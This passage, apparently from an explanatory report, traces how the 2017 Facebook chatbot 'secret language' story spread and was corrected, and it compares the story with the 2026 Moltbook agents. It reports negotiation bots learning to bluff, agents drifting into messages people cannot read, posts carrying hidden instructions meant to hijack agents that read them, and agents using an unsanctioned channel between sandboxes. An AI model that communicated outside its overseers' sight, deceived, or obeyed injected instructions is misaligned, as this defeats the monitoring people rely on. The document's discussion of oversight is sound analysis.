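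India TV reworded the IANS sentence to say that "the report", not the incident, came just days after the spat. That was true, as the Tech Times report appeared five days after Musk's tweet. But India TV's opening sentence still repeated the error by saying that Facebook shut down the system days after the two men sparred. Gadgets 360, the technology site of the broadcaster NDTV, opened with Musk's jibe and kept the IANS sentence about the "incident".

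Analytics India Magazine's *'Balls have zero to me to me'* went further and attributed the shutdown to Zuckerberg himself. It reported that he had said AI was no threat, and that after the incident "he pulled the plug" because "things got out of hand". One section was headed "Mark Vs Musk -- Round 2". The magazine gave no evidence that Zuckerberg was involved, and the phrase "things got out of hand" came from Tech Times. Batra, Lewis and Facebook's spokesperson all said the decision was made by the researchers.

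None of these reports, and none of the fact-checks, quotes Musk or Zuckerberg on the chatbots. Musk did comment on a similar story in 2026, when AI agents on a social network called Moltbook appeared to discuss private channels that people couldn't read. He called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed point at which AI outgrows human control. Kahn reported this in an article comparing Moltbook with the Facebook story, but quoted nothing from Musk about the 2017 experiment.

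### Did the quarrel make the story spread?

Snopes thought it was "probably not a coincidence" that Musk's warning and the chatbots were both among the top stories of July 2017. It argued that the warning had made people think of Skynet, and that the "creepy chatbot" stories followed. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) made a similar case on 2 August, and called misleading articles an attempt to exploit the interest that the quarrel had renewed.

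The timing gives this some support. The experiment had been public for more than six weeks when coverage surged, and the earliest firmly dated shutdown headlines appeared three days after Musk's tweet. Griffin noted that the paper was over a month old but "began to pick up interest this week". Editors who had just covered the quarrel would have had an obvious reason to want a story about Facebook's AI.

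However, the story was already changing without Musk's involvement. Wilson's article came out the day before Musk spoke to the governors. Digital Journal mentioned him only as the founder of OpenAI. IFLScience, PC Gamer and the Independent's revised article, which was one of the most widely copied, did not mention him. "Shut down" and "pull the plug" made attractive headlines without him, and each site that used them made it easier for the next to do so.

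The reports show that journalists connected the two stories and, in several cases, how. They can't show how many people would have read about Bob and Alice if Musk and Zuckerberg had never quarrelled. Neither Snopes nor the Logical Indian offered evidence that would help, such as figures on how often readers shared articles with and without Musk, or accounts from the editors who chose the story. Snopes's "probably" is reasonable if the claim is that the quarrel drew attention to the chatbots. There is much less reason to think the quarrel produced the false story of a panicked shutdown, which had developed on technology sites that were mostly copying one another.

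## The corrections: what researchers and fact-checkers said, and whether they were right

On Monday 31 July, Dhruv Batra came back from a computer vision conference to find his Facebook and Twitter feeds full of "apocalyptic doomsday" posts. He responded on his own Facebook page. The Logical Indian embedded his reply, and Business Standard quoted most of it.

Batra wrote that AI agents inventing a language might alarm people outside the field, but that this was "a well-established sub-field of AI, with publications dating back decades". He explained that agents trying to solve a task often find "unintuitive ways to maximise reward". He objected to the word "shutdown" because changing an experiment's parameters, or settings, was not the same as "unplugging" or "shutting down AI". If it were, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine", meaning stop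 a running program. He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", but named no articles because he feared "continuing this cycle of quotes taken out of context".

Batra was right that the field existed. Facebook's June paper had already cited two studies in which agents invented languages, though both were from 2017 and so don't support his claim of "decades". Mark Liberman, an outsider, also thought such work routine. He wrote on Language Log in June that it was easy to set up artificial worlds in which programs evolve ways of communicating, as easy as building a clockwork figure that plays a keyboard. Batra's remark about reward is harder to confirm, because FAIR published no scores for the agents that drifted, and their odd wording may have earned them no reward.

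### Lewis's statement

Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the team wanted bots that could communicate with people, but in some experiments the bots weren't using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments." The team used additional techniques to get the bots to work as intended.

The last two sentences of this answer repeat Batra's argument about parameters and shutting down AI almost word for word, except that researchers "stop" a job instead of killing it. Lewis may have borrowed from his colleague, or both may have used an agreed text. Either way, the argument has only one source. The published quotations from Batra's post do not include the denial of panic or the admission that the team had stopped some experiments.

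Both men were defending their own work, so what they said before the scare is better evidence. The June paper and Facebook's blog post had already presented the drift as a training problem the researchers had worked around. In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, last updated on 3 July, Lewis (quoted as "Mike Lee") said the team's goal was "to make bots that can negotiate effectively with people". He saw no particular reason for two bots to use human language between themselves. Batra compared the drift to the jargon of a close community, which outsiders find hard to follow. According to the magazine, the researchers were excited by the bots' bluffing and "less happy" about the drift, but only because it got in the way of talking to people.

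Lewis treats the exchange between Bob and Alice the same way in *Deal of No Deal*, the undated slides for a seminar talk. The exchange appears just after the explanation of self-play, as an example of what can go wrong, and the two remedies follow shortly afterwards.

### What stopped

The corrections agreed that Facebook had not panicked, but they disagreed about what it had done.

| Source | What Facebook did, in this account |
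|---|---|
| Lewis, to Snopes | Stopped some experiments and continued the project |
| Facebook's spokesperson, as Rash reported it | Shut down a process in an experimental system, not production software |
| Gizmodo | "did indeed shut down the conversation" |
| Quartz | Stopped work on one prototype and built a smarter bot |
| The Logical Indian | Shut down the project because the AI was "too dumb" |
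| Sneha | Reprogrammed the bots without shutting them down |
| The Register | Shut nothing down and fixed a software bug |

Lewis took part in the work, and his account fits the paper best. "Shut down" therefore had a literal basis, since the team did stop some training runs. Mark Wilson of Fast Company similarly told Sneha that reprogramming the bots probably meant shutting them down for a moment. The inaccurate reports invented the motive, and many also turned a few runs into a whole project or "an AI". Batra's comparison with killing a job also supports this reading. He argued that stopping a program is ordinary, which is a better argument than denying that anyone stopped one.

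The Logical Indian's version is wrong about the project, because FAIR had published its results and released its code in June. Quartz's phrase "smarter bot" is misleading too, because the paper describes the same kind of network trained under different conditions.

CNBC covered Batra's objections on 1 August. The article's web address, which Mitchell (2017) recorded for Georgia Tech, Batra's university, contains the words "facebook ai experiment did not end because bots invented own language". This is true of the project, which did not end, but it goes too far if applied to the experiments that Lewis said he had stopped. The team stopped those because the bots had departed from English.

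### New mistakes

The Register's term "software bug" does not fit the paper, because FAIR's training procedure worked as designed and the drift resulted from that design. Fast Company and Gizmodo came closer when they described the mistake as the lack of any incentive to use English. But that isn't quite what FAIR corrected, since the published experiment didn't reward English either.

BBC technology reporter Chris Baraniuk looked into the story. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* quotes him rejecting the idea that the bots had invented a language to elude people. He thought it more likely that the networks were modifying human language to interact more successfully, adding that "whether their approach worked or not was another matter". That caution was sensible, and most of the other corrections lacked it. But The Hindu quotes the BBC as saying that the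 bots "were programmed to experiment with language" so that researchers could see how this affected their dominance in the discussion, which was not FAIR's aim. The Logical Indian repeated the claim on 2 August and called the drift "predicted, programmed and mundane".

Several corrections also described the bots' language as easy to understand, with no better evidence than the stories that had called it incomprehensible. Gizmodo called the exchange "a derived shorthand" that became understandable once someone explained it, but the explanation was Batra's hypothetical example about the word "the". Quartz suggested that the bots might use "iii" for "want" or "orange", although the game contained only books, hats and balls. No one had published a decoding, so a reader who had seen only the printed exchange was right to find it unintelligible.

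The Hindu's readers' editor, who deals with complaints and errors at the Indian newspaper, gave a rare account of how a newsroom handled the story. On 1 August the paper's Metroplus section printed an agency report about the shutdown. Its editors thought the story worth running because it came after Musk and Zuckerberg's public argument. This is direct evidence, from one newspaper, that the argument helped get the story published.

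The editors of the main section rejected the same report. They asked who the primary source was, which experts the agency had interviewed and what the technical development was, and found that the agency was repeating another website's report. Technology reporters published corrections within 12 hours. The readers' editor then made a sourcing mistake himself when he credited Gizmodo with interviewing the researchers, because Gizmodo had taken its quotations from Fast Company. The corrections therefore contain less independent evidence than a reader might assume from their number. Nearly all their information about events inside the laboratory comes from Facebook's publications, its spokesperson, Batra and Lewis.

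### Whether it was a language

Facebook used the word "language" before the newspapers did. It wrote in its June blog post that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", and Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense, they had a simple language".

In June, Adrienne LaFrance of the Atlantic had asked Liberman whether the bots' messages truly counted as language. He said they apparently did in the ordinary sense of the word, since people also call the ones and zeros that control a computer "machine language". He answered "probably not" on whether they resembled a new kind of human language, such as a future version of English, but noted that there wasn't enough information to tell. Human languages are basically spoken or signed, with writing added on top, and it was unclear whether the bots' messages had anything like words, phrases and sentences. He bet that neither the bots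 nor anything directly descended from their code would be around in ten years.

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and a research intern at OpenAI, took a stricter view in The Register. He called the drift "a very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about". He said agents often do better with something like Morse code because their tasks are so limited, and the result is "very simple and never language-like". Without explicit rules, they won't necessarily develop syntax or grammar.

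"Never" is too strong. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, also at OpenAI, had reported earlier in 2017 that their agents combined symbols into simple instructions, which is one of the basic features of grammar. But Lowe's general point holds for Bob and Alice, because no one has shown that their exchanges had any grammar. Lewis, Liberman and Lowe largely agree on the facts but differ over how much structure a code needs to count as a language. Headlines that used the word "language" without qualification let readers assume far more structure than anyone had found.

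### Warwick's warning

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of robotics, disagreed with the researchers about the danger. He told the Sun, in remarks repeated in IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment*, that the episode was "an incredibly important milestone" and that anyone who thought it wasn't dangerous "has got their head in the sand". He argued that nobody knew what the bots were saying, and that bots that could act physically, "particularly military bots", could be lethal. He imagined one bot proposing an action and another answering "Yes". In a longer version of his remarks, in Dunya News' *The mumbling of Facebook in a subtle way*, he added that smart devices could already communicate and that people had "no way of knowing" what passed between them.

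Suppose two machines learn to coordinate through signals that people can't read, and both are allowed to act on their agreements. A supervisor who reads their messages will not see a harmful plan forming, and may learn of it only when the machines carry it out. This argument doesn't require the machines to be malicious, conscious or even very intelligent. The FAIR experiment supports the argument's first step, since agents that began with English drifted into messages people couldn't follow.

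It supports little else that Warwick said. Bob and Alice could only divide imaginary objects. Warwick also called their exchange "the first recorded communication" of its kind, but Mordatch and Abbeel had published an example in March. He offered no evidence for his belief that there had been many more unrecorded cases. The conversation he imagined between military bots is in plain English, and it would be just as dangerous if a person could read it but had no time to intervene. Much of the risk therefore comes from letting machines use weapons without human approval.

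Snopes asked Lewis whether letting AI systems develop their own languages was inherently dangerous, and he said no. He explained that modern systems often solve problems in ways that people find hard to interpret, but always work towards "the goals that were given to them by people". This answers the fear that the bots had acquired aims of their own, but it doesn't answer Warwick. FAIR's agents learned to bluff, without anyone asking them to, while pursuing the goal they had been given.

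Gizmodo replied that if someone connected experimental programs to an army of armed robots, any disaster would result from human negligence. Blaming people for the disaster doesn't make it less likely. Gizmodo did concede that there were probably good reasons not to let intelligent machines use a language people couldn't understand, and that faults in such a system would be hard to trace.

Rash's article for IT managers was more practical. He didn't think it much of a problem that machines might create a language, but he argued that their owners need to audit the results and so "need to understand what they're up to". He recommended monitoring whatever an AI system exchanges with other systems. FAIR's remedies suggest that keeping messages readable was feasible for small bargaining agents, but we can't infer much from them about how hard it would be for more capable systems.

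### The part played by publicity

Zachary Lipton, who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor of machine learning, told The Register that the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". He found the work interesting and didn't blame only journalists for the scare. He said large corporate laboratories were "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs" in a way most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming. He also said companies were publishing articles with "the look and feel of journalism" that made little or no effort to be objective or sceptical. Facebook had recently advertised for an AI editor to run campaigns about its research.

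Facebook's blog post on the negotiation agents supports him. In it, Facebook claimed that the bots could "think intelligently about what to say", and that while people sometimes walk away without a deal, the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". But in the paper, the best agent often failed to reach a deal with people. According to IBTimes UK, Facebook also gave Fast Company some of the chatter between Bob and Alice.

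Still, the blog post mentioned the private language only briefly, in a technical passage that also explained the remedy. Facebook's publicity made the bots sound more like thinking beings than they were, but it gave no reason to report that the engineers had panicked.

### The story returns

The story kept circulating after the corrections. In 2021 a website reposted the Sun's article, and USA Today fact-checked the shutdown claim. In early 2026 people compared the story to another group of AI agents that appeared to seek privacy.

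These agents were on Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents post and people may only watch. Besides the talk of private channels, there was a report on one technology site that an AI was urging others to invent a secret language. Kahn interviewed Batra for Fortune magazine. Batra, who had since co-founded Yutori, a company that builds AI agents, said, "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out over and over again." He thought people wanted to see intention and agency in things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and that this revealed more about people than about bots.

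Bob and Alice drifted because training kept changing them in response to their scores. The models on Moltbook had already been trained, and nothing they posted there changed their parameters. According to Kahn, they had learned from huge amounts of human text, including science fiction and Reddit users asking to talk privately, and they wrote what seemed likely on a forum for bots. Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". The training text probably also included news coverage of the 2017 experiment.

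Kahn added that such models learn "only a tiny bit" through reinforcement learning. That claim was already doubtful in February 2026, a year after DeepSeek described using reinforcement learning extensively to train R1. But the explanation doesn't depend on that claim, because the agents weren't being trained while they posted.

People had also produced some of the evidence. A researcher who examined the three most widely shared screenshots about private communication linked two of them to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that didn't exist. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) similarly found that posts encouraging a related belief, that the agents were becoming conscious, were concentrated in the parts of the site where human influence was strongest.

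At least one post about a private language was real, not a fake screenshot. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists "Moltspeak v0.1", posted on 31 January, which presented a language "designed by six agents who argued about whether it should exist". Announcing a language in English on a public site is quite different from drifting away from English in training. It also isn't clear how much users prompted the agents, as Batra said of Moltbook posts in general.

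Moltbook did have more ordinary dangers. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent act on its user's computer and online. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. The security firm Wiz found an unprotected database with 1.5 million API keys, the codes that give programs access to online services. Batra called OpenClaw "a security nightmare" and said he wouldn't put it on any personal device.

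Batra and Kahn did not entirely dismiss the idea of a private machine language. Some researchers want to rely far more on reinforcement learning, perhaps with agents that keep learning as they interact with the world. Kahn thought it quite likely that such agents, if they had to cooperate, would develop ways of communicating that people might struggle to decipher and monitor. Agents can also communicate without permission in other ways. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes using an unsanctioned channel, though this is a separate matter from whether the 2017 story was true.
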